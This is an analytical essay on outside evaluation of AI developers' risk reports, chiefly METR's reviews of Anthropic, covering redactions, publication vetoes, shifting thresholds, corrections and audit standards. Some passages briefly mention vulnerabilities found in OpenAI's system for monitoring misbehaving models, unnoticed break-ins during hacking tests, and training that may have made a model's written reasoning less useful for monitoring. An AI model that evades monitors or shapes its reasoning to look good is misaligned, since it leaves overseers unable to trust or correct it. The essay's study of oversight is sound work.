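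How confident a company needs to be depends on the costs of being wrong. If it takes extra precautions too early, it wastes some money and slows its staff down. If it takes them too late, someone may steal a model that can greatly speed up a rival's research. Let *C* be the cost of unnecessary precautions and *L* the loss from taking them too late. The company should act once the probability that it has crossed the threshold is above

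$$\frac{C}{C + L}$$

If being late is nine times as bad as being early, Anthropic should act once the probability that it has crossed the threshold reaches 10 per cent. METR didn't give a number for "plausible", but most people would use the word for a probability higher than 10 per cent. So even if the August report was right that Anthropic was probably below the threshold, that may not have been a good enough reason to wait.

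METR's work has to meet the same standard. METR had to leave out most of the evidence behind its acceleration estimate, so the public version establishes less than METR may know. Mother Jones quotes a sceptic who said it was "missing too much". He could accept that METR's researchers reached a reasonable conclusion and still think METR hadn't given the public enough reason to agree.

### Why the faults recur

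Several of the problems in these reports come from saturated tests. A test can rule out a dangerous ability only if a dangerous model would do noticeably better than the model under test. Once scores approach the maximum, no model can do noticeably better, so the developer needs a harder test or a different kind of evidence.

For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic said that a biology benchmark called LAB-Bench had saturated and was no longer a valid test for ruling out danger. But *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* points out that Anthropic didn't repeat or mention this warning in its report on the Claude 4 models. It said only that the models were below the threshold on that test.

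Developers whose tests have saturated tend to rely more on surveys and general judgement, the kinds of evidence that METR criticised most in May. A developer's confidence should fall as its tests saturate, unless it finds something better to replace them. Anthropic was therefore right to sound less confident about automated research in August, even though it kept the same rating.

Anthropic's conclusions have held up better than its arguments. METR agreed with the company about the level of risk in October 2025, and again in May and November 2026. Anthropic deserves only limited credit for this, because catastrophes are rare, and someone who wrote "low" on every report without running any tests would have had the same record. A good argument is valuable because it would lead to a different conclusion if the facts were different, and a run of correct conclusions can't show that Anthropic's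 arguments would do this.

Anthropic's reports have more documented faults partly because Anthropic invited someone to look for them. METR has not published a comparable series of reviews of other developers' conclusions about their risks, and its review of OpenAI's work on gpt-oss covered only the method. According to Stein-Perlman, xAI wasn't testing its models for dangerous capabilities at all in mid-2025, so it had no argument based on such tests for a reviewer to criticise.

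This evidence does not show how Anthropic's reports compare with its competitors'. The agreement between METR and Anthropic is also only one case. Mother Jones reports that some critics doubt METR can act as a check on Anthropic because it depends on the company's cooperation. METR's harsh verdict in May is some evidence that it can, but reviews by an organisation with different methods and funding would be better evidence.

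### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic responded to the reviews in March and May by revising the text of its reports. METR's verdict on the May revisions shows that rewording could fix only some of the problems. The company could correct a miscounted answer or describe its survey more carefully, but the survey was still small, and fixing the remaining problems required new evidence and a different question.

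By August, Anthropic had made changes that addressed two of METR's objections, though it may have made them for other reasons. In February it had asked whether a model could automate research, but the threshold in its July policy concerned how much AI was speeding up progress. The company could therefore cross that threshold long before AI replaced any researchers. The August report also covered how capabilities had grown over time, which can reveal a change earlier than a survey about replacing staff. Mowshowitz observes that Anthropic's definitions of its risk thresholds had generally become more detailed.

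These changes made it easier for an outsider to disagree with Anthropic. In May, METR's most basic objection was that the company had overlooked the possibility of acceleration. In November, METR could compare the company's stated rate of progress with a defined threshold and say that the July models had plausibly crossed that threshold, though it needed Anthropic's private data to do so.

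## What can an outside evaluator publish when the developer controls the evidence?

METR could judge that Anthropic's July models had plausibly crossed a threshold because Anthropic had shown it private data. Anthropic also decided how much of that data METR could publish. Outside evaluators accept such terms because they have no other way to study unreleased models, internal records and the staff who work with them. In return for access, the developer may ask for the right to comment on a report, remove parts of it or block its publication.

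Developers have good reasons to want some control. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, which carries a Reuters investigation, describes companies' fears that evaluators could take trade secrets to rivals. But a trade secret can also be evidence of risk. If a company found a training method that doubled its rate of progress, competitors would want to know how it worked, but the public would also have reason to know about it because dangerous abilities might arrive sooner.

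The developer also controls what evaluators see. When METR and Redwood Research investigated the attack on Hugging Face, they planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. OpenAI supplied a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after the investigators had pointed out gaps in the data. If they had stopped after two days, their report could have misled readers even if they had been free to publish all of it.

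### How the terms have changed

METR ran its first pilots, on GPT-4 and Claude in 2023, under non-disclosure agreements. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* asks people not to call them audits, because they provided no meaningful oversight. Some later agreements required METR to submit its reports for the company's approval. METR dropped that requirement for the public version of its Frontier Risk Report.

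| Engagement | What the developer could do | What METR told readers about changes |
|---|---|---|
| Certain evaluations before 2026 | Review the report and approve or refuse publication | This varied between reports |
| Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | Leave silently, redact or anonymise its own non-public information, and comment on a draft one week ahead, but not veto the public report | METR noted redactions only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk |
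| Hugging Face investigation, August 2026 | Redact non-public information and comment on the draft | METR and Redwood described their edits and said nothing else important to their conclusions had gone |
| Review of Anthropic's misalignment section, October 2026 | Veto publication or redact any part | Anthropic redacted nothing |
| Assessment of acceleration at Anthropic, November 2026 | Redact any non-public information | METR could say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether findings depended on it |

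The terms did not improve steadily. Anthropic had a veto in October but not over the industry report in May. Jurkovic and colleagues, however, expect different terms in future.

The Frontier Risk Report allowed companies to exit silently at any point before they approved the release of any non-public information. METR wrote a private report for each company before that stage, so a company could have read damaging findings about itself and then left. Readers know which four companies stayed, but not whether any others left.

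This could make the industry look safer than it is. Suppose that one company in five has a serious problem, and that half of those companies leave. The share with a serious problem then falls from 20 per cent to about 11. An evaluator could prevent this by naming the participants before the work begins, though some companies might then refuse to join. METR's choice is understandable because it was running a pilot and needed volunteers, but there is less reason to offer a silent exit once companies have taken part.

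A veto has a similar effect on reviews. If a developer asks four outsiders to review a poor report, and each has a 30 per cent chance of being too generous, the chance that at least one review is favourable is

$$1 - 0.7^4 \approx 0.76$$

A developer could publish one review and block the others. There is no evidence that Anthropic has done this, and METR changed only minor points in the October review after hearing the company's comments. But a reader who sees one published review can't rule out that others were blocked unless evaluators announce their reviews when they start.

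### What Anthropic removed in November

METR's assessment of acceleration had the best access of any of these engagements and also some of the heaviest redactions. METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. According to METR's statement in ETV Bharat, Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative from the public version. This doesn't necessarily mean that Anthropic removed most of the pages.

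Anthropic removed the detailed description of the data METR had seen, leaving readers with a summary list. It also removed the analysis of possible bottlenecks, as Mowshowitz notes, and limited how METR could present more detailed estimates of acceleration. METR could still publish its overall conclusions about risk. A German translation of the assessment, uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, adds that METR found some of the redactions hard to describe clearly without revealing what Anthropic had told it to remove. METR therefore included a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

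Readers know that METR changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times, but without the missing analysis, they can't see why. An economist who thought METR had underestimated one shortage would have no calculation to correct.

METR acknowledged that the assessment didn't let the public weigh the evidence and reach its own conclusions. It said that people must rely on METR's judgement more than is ideal for such an important subject. Cotra wanted outside investigations to avoid this kind of dependence.

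Hidden evidence can persuade readers only as far as they trust the evaluator. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that progress at a company has doubled. The reader also believes that the evaluator would report a doubling 80 per cent of the time if it had happened and 20 per cent of the time if it hadn't. After the evaluator reports a doubling, the reader's estimate should be

$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.8}{0.3 \times 0.8 + 0.7 \times 0.2} \approx 0.63$$

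The evaluator may be 95 per cent sure after seeing the records, but a reader who is 63 per cent sure cannot reach that confidence without seeing them too.

### Was Anthropic right to remove so much?

Sam McCandlish defended the redactions on two grounds, commercial secrecy and the danger of giving other developers a roadmap for going faster. In the statement that ETV Bharat reproduces, he argued that such a roadmap would worsen the risks METR was worried about. He accepted there was a trade-off and said Anthropic was still assessing it. He said METR had complete independence to form its own conclusions.

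The argument that publishing evidence would give rivals a roadmap is strong for some of the evidence. METR saw historical data on the efficiency of Anthropic's algorithms and figures on how well the company used its computers. A rival could learn from these which kinds of research had worked and copy them. Publishing the data to warn people about fast progress could therefore speed up that progress.

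The argument is weaker for evidence such as staff surveys or total lines of code, which show how much faster work has become without explaining how to speed it up. Outsiders can't tell how much of the missing evidence was of this kind, or which reason led Anthropic to remove any particular item. Both reasons support keeping the same facts secret, and Anthropic had a financial interest in protecting its secrets because it was planning to sell its shares to the public later that month.

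Anthropic could reduce this doubt by giving a reason for each group of redactions, and METR could say whether it found the reasons convincing. METR did this in October 2025, when it compared the redacted and unredacted versions of Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage and judged that the company's publicly stated reasons justified the redactions on balance. A reader who trusts METR learns more from that judgement than from the company's own assurance.

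Mowshowitz wanted fewer redactions but was willing to accept them if METR could not have produced the report otherwise. He also urged Congress to subpoena Anthropic for the full report and whatever else the company knows. The sceptic who found the assessment "missing too much" put more weight on what the public could check. They disagree partly about what would have happened without this deal, which outsiders don't know. If Anthropic would have refused METR access, even a heavily redacted assessment is a gain. If it would have accepted lighter redactions after a harder negotiation, METR gave up evidence that the public could have had.

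### How a redaction summary works

A redaction summary states whether the developer had the right to remove material, whether it did so, and whether the conclusions depend on what it removed. METR's review of Anthropic's section on automated research was published on the same day as the assessment. METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had removed material and whether the conclusions depended on that material.

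If the developer removed nothing from the report, readers can assume they have all the evidence the authors wanted to publish. If it removed only unimportant material, the authors should have been able to reach the same conclusions from the public version. If it removed important material, readers have to rely partly on the authors' judgement and should give the conclusions less weight than the authors do.

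METR's evaluation of GPT-5 is an example of the second case. In a comment on the forum LessWrong, Lucas Sato listed what was missing: details of the "assurance checklist" that OpenAI had completed, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report METR had given OpenAI. He said none of these redactions affected METR's conclusions. The list is more useful than a bare assurance because readers can judge for themselves whether the omissions matter. For example, since METR relied on OpenAI's answers to the checklist, a reader might still want to see the exact wording.

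Redaction summaries fail when authors and readers disagree about what is important. In the Frontier Risk Report, METR stated that it had explicitly noted any redacted information important to its conclusions. It also admitted that companies had removed several interesting details that supported its main claims, and that deciding which redactions to mention was subjective. METR cared whether its overall conclusion would change, but a reader studying one company's monitoring system might have cared much more about one of the removed details.

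Redactions also don't show what evidence the evaluator never saw. METR disclosed the limits on its access during the acceleration assessment, but it couldn't say whether the missing information would have changed its conclusion. An evaluator with poor access and no redactions may therefore know less than one with excellent access and many redactions.

A summary also may not show which way the hidden evidence points, and secret evidence often seems stronger than it is because nobody can point out its weaknesses. Mowshowitz took METR to be implying that it had a stronger case for acceleration than it could publish. He may be right, but METR was unsure how to interpret much of the hidden evidence.

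Evaluators could solve much of this problem by giving two estimates, one from all the evidence and one from the public evidence alone. METR's assessment comes close, with a published measurement of 1.9 times and an overall judgement of about 2 times. The hidden evidence apparently did little to change the central figure, though it may have affected METR's confidence in it. The redactions probably matter more for judging whether AI caused the acceleration and whether anything will stop it, because readers can't answer either question from the public measurement.

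### Pressure without a veto

An evaluator may soften a report even when nobody else has the power to change it. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US Science Envoy for AI who runs Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know they could lose their privileged access, because a company they anger can choose someone else next time.

METR has been unusually open about this pressure. It wrote that its need for good working relationships with companies affected the design of the Frontier Risk Report and smaller decisions. It let companies exit silently, set a relatively high bar for disputing redactions, and avoided inviting comparisons between companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims because they were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.

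Careful authors often leave out claims they can't defend, so this last admission isn't necessarily damaging. It would be a problem if METR were less strict with flattering claims supported by equally weak evidence. Many small, reasonable omissions could then make a company look better than it is without any sentence being false. METR stands by its conclusions, but readers can't check whether it was equally strict with both kinds of claim, because the omitted claims aren't in the report.

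The Indian Express reports that the Hugging Face investigators changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their report after hearing from OpenAI. They also said that their worry about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had influenced their drafting and redactions. Emphasis can matter a great deal because far more people will read a finding on the first page than the same finding in an appendix.

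METR avoids one obvious conflict of interest by refusing payment for its evaluations. It is funded by donations, and METR's *Updates* announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. But METR accepts free access to models and free tokens, the units in which developers measure and charge for model use. Its donations could presumably pay for many tokens for public models, but they couldn't buy access to an unreleased model if the developer refused to provide it, so they can't remove METR's most important dependence on developers.

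METR's record is some evidence that it doesn't simply protect this access. It judged Anthropic's February argument on automated research inadequate, and in November, just before Anthropic's planned share sale, it found that the public August report had understated acceleration. Anthropic also deserves some credit for inviting METR back after the first verdict. But outsiders can see only the criticisms METR published, so they can't tell how many it softened.

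### Trade secrets and personnel

To prevent leaks, companies have discussed having their own employees watch embedded evaluators at work, and barring evaluators at one company from working at another at the same time. Staff may be less willing to describe a problem when a colleague is in the room. The ban would also make it harder to compare companies, because no one person could see evidence from two of them at once.

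Evaluators can reduce the need for such rules by protecting information well. METR (2026) describes several layers of security, including approved devices, a list of permitted applications and controls that let researchers see transcripts only from models they have permission to study. Leaks are still possible. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key for using public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. Developers can reasonably ask for strong security after such incidents, which are a better reason to limit where METR stores evidence than to limit what it concludes.

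### Standards for independence

On 14 October 2026, METR set out its approach to risk assessment. It asked developers to allow private interviews with staff and timely publication of assessments, and to be open about redactions and limits on access, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Employees may reveal more in private, prompt publication prevents a company from delaying bad news until it no longer matters, and openness about limits helps readers judge how far to trust the result.

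METR's approach still allows redactions, as long as METR can disclose them. This is a realistic compromise when the developer can refuse access, but the November assessment shows how much evidence can go unpublished even when the evaluator follows such rules.

The AI Evaluator Forum's standard, AEF-1, covers the independence, access and transparency of outside evaluations. METR staff contributed to it. It makes sense for evaluators to help write the rules because they know the practical problems, but a standard would be more convincing if people who rely on evaluations, such as regulators and customers, also had a say.

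More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, have signed a separate letter setting out minimum conditions. They want evaluators to control their findings, have broad access to AI companies and be safe from retaliation. If every evaluator insisted on these conditions, a developer could no longer reject a strict evaluator and hire a more compliant one, though it could still decline outside evaluation altogether. As long as some firms haven't signed, a developer could also hire one of those.

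SecureBio follows principles that expand on AEF-1, a voluntary standard, but still needs Anthropic's approval to publish its reviews. Even if evaluators commit to working independently, the right to publish what they find in confidential records has to come from the developer or the law.

### What happened to the September pledges?

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for embedded evaluators, who work inside AI companies with access similar to that of employees. He said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control." OpenAI agreed within days that evaluators should have "editorial independence."

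Two people told Reuters that as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators published in their negotiations with them. One person said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have changed by 8 October. Anthropic replied that the account of strict editorial control didn't fit all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and what they published. For new firms, it reserved the right to comment on and approve their reports. OpenAI said it was following its usual practice of redacting confidential information and was not seeking the right to approve whole reports.

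On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic could not veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and company practices, but it could require narrowly defined redactions. METR could challenge these in public without revealing the removed information.

CNA describes three levels of access that Anthropic is developing:

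- At the first level, evaluators do narrow investigations and need approval to publish. SecureBio is at this level while it reviews the chemical and biological chapter of the August risk report.
- Evaluators at the second receive more information and can publish without approval, though Anthropic can still redact their work.
- At the third, they have access like an employee's and similar publication rights to the second. METR is the only evaluator there.

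Giving a new evaluator less sensitive information until it has shown that it can protect it is sensible, but this doesn't clearly justify requiring approval for its conclusions too. Anthropic could redact secrets from a newcomer's report in the same way as from METR's, without deciding whether the public sees the rest. Currently, a company can promote the evaluators it gets on with, which gives the others a reason to be agreeable.

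How much METR gained depends on how narrow the redactions turn out to be. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* gives customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture as examples of what Anthropic can ask METR to remove. CNA instead says METR can't see information in these three categories at all. Many of the records behind the November assessment, such as surveys, headcounts and spending on AI agents, seem to fall outside these categories.

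The November redactions don't show that Anthropic broke its new promise, because the assessment began well before the embedded programme and McCandlish said the two were separate. METR could better test the promise by repeating the assessment under the new terms. If Anthropic again removed most of the best evidence, its definition of "narrow" would cover too much to be useful.

Other pledges have made less visible progress. Anthropic named Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, as its first embedded evaluator in September, but the two were still working out what Faculty could see and how it would report. OpenAI promised a similar arrangement. It let a METR employee and a Redwood employee spend three weeks testing its system for monitoring misbehaving models, and METR reported on 22 October that they had found several new vulnerabilities. This access was useful, but a three-week test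 of one system is much narrower than a continuing right to investigate the company.

Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to banking, where regulators station permanent inspectors in the largest banks. The access may be similar, but a bank can't choose its regulator or dismiss inspectors whose findings it dislikes. Anthropic chose METR and set the terms, so METR's independence still depends partly on Anthropic continuing to value that independence.

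### A full report for a regulator

Redactions would do less harm if someone outside both the company and the evaluator could read the complete report. According to PulseAugur's summary, METR has suggested sharing sensitive information with government bodies, outside researchers or trusted intermediaries. For the November assessment, a regulator could have received all 100 pages while the public got the shorter version.

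| | Full confidential report | Public summary |
|---|---|---|
| What readers can check | How each conclusion follows from the internal records | Whether the published evidence is consistent with the conclusions |
| Who can use it | A few officials with the right expertise and security | Anyone, including critics and rival researchers |
| Main danger | Officials may miss a mistake, leak a secret or ignore bad news | The developer may remove the evidence that matters most |

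Unlike the public, the regulator could check whether METR's estimate of acceleration followed from the private data, whether METR's findings on bottlenecks were sound, and whether Anthropic had removed more than it needed to. If the regulator held reports on several companies, it could also compare them without publishing any company's secrets.

A second opinion would make the public conclusion more credible. The reader whose estimate rose from 30 to 63 per cent after hearing from one evaluator should raise it to about 87 per cent if an equally reliable and independent regulator reaches the same conclusion. The gain would be smaller if the regulator trusted METR's summaries, or if both saw only records the company had selected. The regulator should therefore be able to ask for evidence that isn't in the report.

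Officials would also need enough technical knowledge to disagree with METR, and some protection from politicians who might want a particular answer. Even a capable regulator couldn't replace the public summary. The forum user dprkay could refit METR's chart of acceleration only because METR had published it, and a small team reading it confidentially might not have thought to try a different curve.

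The public version should include as much evidence as the evaluator can safely publish, along with a short statement from the regulator. For example, officials could say that they read the whole report and examined the original records, agreed with the estimate but found the evidence on bottlenecks weak, and thought one group of redactions was unnecessary. That would tell the public much more than a statement that the regulator had received the report.

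## How can the authors of a report be held to what they claimed?

If a regulator with the full report finds that one of its claims was wrong, that alone doesn't oblige anyone to correct it. Authors can bind themselves in advance by making claims that later events could contradict. After publication, they can correct their mistakes or ask an auditor to vouch for the report, and they may face penalties for misleading people. Audits and penalties have more force than promises, but they depend on authors having made specific claims, because an auditor or a court can do little with a claim too vague to be false.

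### Claims that later events can contradict

The claim "risk is low" is compatible with almost any outcome. Anthropic's definition of doubled progress is much easier to hold the company to. A footnote in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives an example. If computing power normally grows threefold over some period and algorithms become three times as efficient, the combined gain is ninefold. Doubled progress would be roughly an 81-fold gain in the same time. The baseline has to cover at least three generations of models, so Anthropic can't choose a few slow months as the baseline.

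Readers helped make the definition more precise by noticing that an earlier version could also mean doubling researchers' productivity, which is a lower bar. Anthropic ruled out that reading in April 2026.

Authors can also publish dated goals and record whether they met them, as Anthropic does in its Frontier Safety Roadmap. On 29 March 2026 its staff finished an internal report on data retention, and Anthropic (2026) promised to publish a new goal on the subject within six weeks or announce that it wouldn't. It posted a further entry on 5 May, five days before the deadline, which anyone can check. But goals about activity are the easiest to meet, and outsiders learn the least about risk from them. Anthropic completed one, on ambitious security research, by choosing two projects and starting work on them, which doesn't show that its models are any harder to steal.

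Predictions with probabilities are more informative because readers can score them. One common measure is the Brier score,

$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

where *p* is the probability the author gave, *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and a lower score is better. Suppose two authors each make ten predictions about whether some safeguard will fail within six months, and four of the safeguards fail. An author who said 40 per cent every time scores 0.24. One who said 5 per cent every time scores 0.36, so false reassurance costs more than honest doubt.

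Nobody can score a forecast of catastrophe in time to learn from it, so authors would have to predict smaller events that bear on the same argument. For example, Anthropic wrote in August 2026 that one safety failure had made it think other, similar failures were more likely. It could have given a probability that it would find another failure of comparable size by its next risk report.

### When the threshold moves

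A developer can also escape a commitment by changing it. In a 2024 protocol for testing how well models can act on their own, METR recommended setting very cautious thresholds. It suggested that a developer whose model reached one should often pause and build better tests, since the result might be a false alarm. But METR noted that this could undermine the accountability that advance commitments are meant to create, because the developer would be writing the new tests under intense pressure to get a particular result.

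METR's own scoring method shows how little a developer would have to change. It sorts tasks into levels by how long they take a person, adds up the model's success rates across the levels to get a total *L*, and converts that total into a time in hours:

$$H = \frac{4^{L}}{60}$$

In one of METR's examples, a model succeeds on 100, 94, 80, 50 and 10 per cent of tasks at five levels, from a few minutes to a day. These rates add up to 3.34, which gives a score of 1.7 hours. If harder tasks lowered the success rate at each level by 10 points, the total would be 2.84 and the score about 0.85 hours. METR thought substantial risk was unlikely for a model that scored below one hour, so a modest redesign of the tasks would bring this model under that threshold.

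Repeating a test can have the same effect. If a dangerous model has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly passing one test, it has a 23 per cent chance of passing at least one of five independent tests. METR's protocol allows a developer to repeat its tests until the result is clearly below the threshold, but only with a statistical correction for stopping when the results are favourable. Otherwise the developer has to treat the model as above the threshold.

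Anthropic changed its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, CB-2, on 26 May 2026. According to the summary *CB Threat Models*, the earlier version covered models that could "significantly help" threat actors, such as expert-backed teams with moderate resources, to make weapons far more destructive than COVID-19. The new version covers models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce expertise. A well-funded team could use such a model to make a weapon without recruiting one of the few hundred world-leading specialists it would otherwise need.

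About two weeks later, Anthropic wrote in the system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It still judged that the model didn't cross CB-2, but said this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models.

The close similarity between "significantly uplift" and "significantly help" doesn't establish that Mythos 5 would have crossed the old threshold. The old wording required damage far beyond COVID-19, while the new wording requires only comparable damage, so the revision made the threshold easier to reach in that respect, though harder in another. Anthropic also had a sensible reason for the change. Almost any good research assistant significantly helps a team of experts, and a threshold that every such tool crosses can't identify the dangerous ones. The timing is still a problem, because Anthropic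 changed the rule just before publishing a close decision under it, and outsiders can't tell how the decision would have gone under the old wording.

Mowshowitz expects this to happen again. He thinks that if a model technically crosses a threshold but seems harmless, its developer will change the threshold or find another way around it. He also expects a developer to act if a model is obviously dangerous but falls short of the threshold on a technicality. He accepts that developers sometimes need to relax a rule, because they would write lenient rules if they could never relax them. But he wants a much higher bar for changing a rule while a decision is pending, and wants companies to make some real sacrifice to keep a promise that now looks foolish.

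In 2025, the publication Obsolete reported that Anthropic had dropped a promise, made in its 2023 policy, to define its fourth level of safeguards, ASL-4, by the time it reached the third. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, a spokesperson called the 2023 policy outdated and pointed to a revision from October 2024. Anthropic later added that its current policy did define the capability thresholds for ASL-4. The company had disclosed the change in a marked-up copy of the policy but not in its main version history, so readers could easily have missed it.

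Developers could judge the next model under both the old and new wording of their rules, which would leave them free to improve the rules. Anthropic would then have had to publish two answers on Mythos 5. If both answers were no, the revision would have looked harmless. If only the old wording gave a yes, the company would have had to defend the difference. An outside expert could also approve a new threshold before the developer sees the next model's results, which is close to what METR asked for in 2024.

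### Correcting a published report

A claim can also fail because its authors didn't know something important about their own systems. Anthropic's August 2026 account of its bioweapon filters is the best example so far.

From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters that block dangerous biological requests did not run on traffic from the outside contractors who give feedback on Anthropic's models. About 50,000 people had this unfiltered access. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes how the setting that turned off blocking also turned off the record of what the filters would have blocked, so nothing reached a reviewer. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, but many of these vendors had no screening that could have stopped even someone trying to make known weapons.

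To find out whether anyone had misused the models, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message people had sent. TNW reports that Sonnet 5 flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and all but 62 of the other 440 came from deliberate attempts to test the models. Staff read those 62 and 30 of the deliberate tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

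This is fairly reassuring, but it depends on how many dangerous transcripts Sonnet 5 missed. Staff could check this by reading a random sample of the others, but they would have to read about 400,000 and find nothing dangerous to show with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 1,000 of the 133 million exchanges were dangerous. It would take less work to mix a few hundred known dangerous transcripts into the data and count how many the model catches.

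Anthropic then corrected its February rating, which had called the risk from known chemical and biological weapons very low. The February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", and Anthropic now considers the risk at that time to have been low rather than very low. It disclosed the old rating, the new one and the mistake that explains the difference, which is more than most readers could have demanded. Anthropic could easily have said nothing, since the period had already passed.

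A correction helps only those who see it, and someone who downloaded the February report still has a document that gives the risk as very low. Two copies of Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on the company's servers differ by one word, with overall alignment risk rated "low" in one and "very low" in the other. The "low" copy is presumably the later one, since Anthropic raised its misalignment rating in August, but a reader needs a dated note to be sure. METR avoided this confusion with its May review by publishing the original and updated versions together.

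Anthropic had less control over when it discovered some of its other failures. It began reviewing the transcripts of its hacking tests on 23 July, prompted by OpenAI's disclosure of a similar problem two days earlier. Rep. Casar's office points out that the earliest break-in had by then gone unnoticed for about three months, and that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggests its own systems would have caught it. Voluntary correction can deal only with mistakes that the authors find.

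### Who should reissue a report when a test turns out to be faulty?

Many reports rely on the same benchmark, so one flaw can affect all of them. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks from real software projects, which OpenAI helped to select in 2024. Developers have repeatedly cited their models' scores on it at launch. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 tasks that models often failed. The Decoder reported that at least 59.4 per cent of those tasks had faulty checks that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. It later found that about 30 per cent of the tasks in another coding benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, were broken.

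The audit figure of 59.4 per cent comes to about 82 tasks, or at least 16 per cent of the whole benchmark. Suppose a model had solved 300 of the 500 tasks, or 60 per cent. If it failed all 82 faulty tasks, it solved 300 of the other 418, or about 72 per cent. But if it had memorised some of the answers, its real ability could be below 60 per cent. Because faulty tasks can lower a score and memorised answers can raise it, no single correction factor can fix an old score.

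Whether an old report needs changing depends on what its authors used the score for. Suppose a developer wrote that its model was safe to release because it scored 20 per cent on SWE-bench Pro, below a threshold of 25. If the model failed every broken task, it solved nearly 29 per cent of the working ones, so the evidence no longer puts it below the threshold and the developer has to revisit its conclusion. If the same score appeared only in a chart of product features, a note beside the chart would be enough.

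A benchmark's maintainers can announce a flaw in it, but they don't know every argument that relied on the benchmark. Whoever published a conclusion should therefore be responsible for correcting it. An outside evaluator that relied on a developer's score should also correct its own report, and the developer should tell the evaluator about the flaw. Authors who list the premises behind each conclusion can search their old reports for a premise that has proved false.

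Mistakes in training can spread in the same way. Monitoring a model's written reasoning works only if training hasn't taught the model to make that reasoning look good. Anthropic disclosed in August that its graders had accidentally been able to see this reasoning in some training runs. This happened in 5.1 per cent of the training episodes Anthropic checked for Mythos Preview and 2.7 per cent for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Mowshowitz, the company believes the error made Mythos Preview's reasoning substantially less useful for monitoring. Any report that relied on monitoring that model's reasoning, whoever wrote it, needs at least a note on whether its conclusion still holds.

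In the United States, a publicly traded company that decides investors should no longer rely on its past financial statements must announce this within four business days. AI developers could adopt the same practice for their reports without waiting for a law. They could publish a short notice that names the affected report and conclusion, then publish the full correction when it is ready.

### What an auditor would have to sign

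Corrections still depend on authors finding and admitting their own mistakes. In financial auditing, by contrast, a company's managers make statements about its accounts, and a named outside firm gathers evidence and signs an opinion on whether those statements are free of material errors, meaning errors big enough to change a reader's decision.

Auditors offer two levels of confidence. With reasonable assurance, the level of an ordinary annual audit, they do enough work to give a positive opinion, such as "the accounts present the company's position fairly". With limited assurance, they mostly ask questions and look for anything implausible, then say only that nothing has come to their attention to make them think the accounts are wrong. Neither is a guarantee, but an auditor who gives limited assurance is much less likely to find a problem.

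The classifier gap shows the difference between limited and reasonable assurance. For limited assurance, an auditor might have asked Anthropic whether its bioweapon filters were running, looked at the logs, and found nothing wrong. The staff would have answered honestly, and the logs for the affected traffic were blank. For reasonable assurance, the auditor would have had to send test messages through the system or inspect the raw traffic. The filters weren't running on any contractor traffic, so a single test message sent as a contractor would have revealed the problem.

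The auditor would still have had to think of trying the contractors' system, which Anthropic's February report hadn't treated as a source of risk. An auditor who worked through the company's own list of risks would have confirmed everything on it and missed the gap. To find debts that a company has left out of its accounts, financial auditors trace back from its later payments instead of starting from its list of debts. An AI auditor could similarly start from records of all the computing power a model used and check which safeguards covered each part of that use.

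An auditor also needs definite statements to check. For an evaluation report, they might be these:

- The developer ran every test that it describes, on the version of the model that it names.
- It included all the tests that it ran for this purpose, including those with unwelcome results.
- The scores match the original records.
- The safeguards were working during the whole period and for all the users that the report covers.
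- No event before the coverage date would change the conclusion.

An auditor with good access could give reasonable assurance on most of these today, but not on "The risk of catastrophe is low." Accountants can say whether a profit figure is right because they have agreed rules for calculating profit, whereas AI developers have no agreed rules for calculating risk. They don't even agree on what probability counts as "low". Until they do, an auditor can vouch for the evidence given for a low-risk claim but can't confirm that the risk is low.

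To sign the stronger kind of opinion, an AI evaluator would also need a standard for how much elicitation is enough, an agreed threshold for material errors, and access that the developer can't withdraw halfway through. It would need a professional body that can discipline it and some liability for careless work, because a signature is worth little if the signer faces no penalty for carelessness. Whoever pays the evaluator should not be able to dismiss it over its findings.

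Anthropic's August report included a review that had almost no independence. The company gave Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it to look for anything that the draft misrepresented, left out or redacted too heavily. The review took 24 minutes. TNW reports that the model criticised one section as "more reassuring than the full record supports", and objected that Anthropic had removed every detail of an incident that was important for judging alignment. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and said that some would have been worth addressing further with more time. A quick check that produces useful criticism is worth having, but this one can't count as assurance because Anthropic made the model, chose what it could see, and was asking it about the risks of models like itself.

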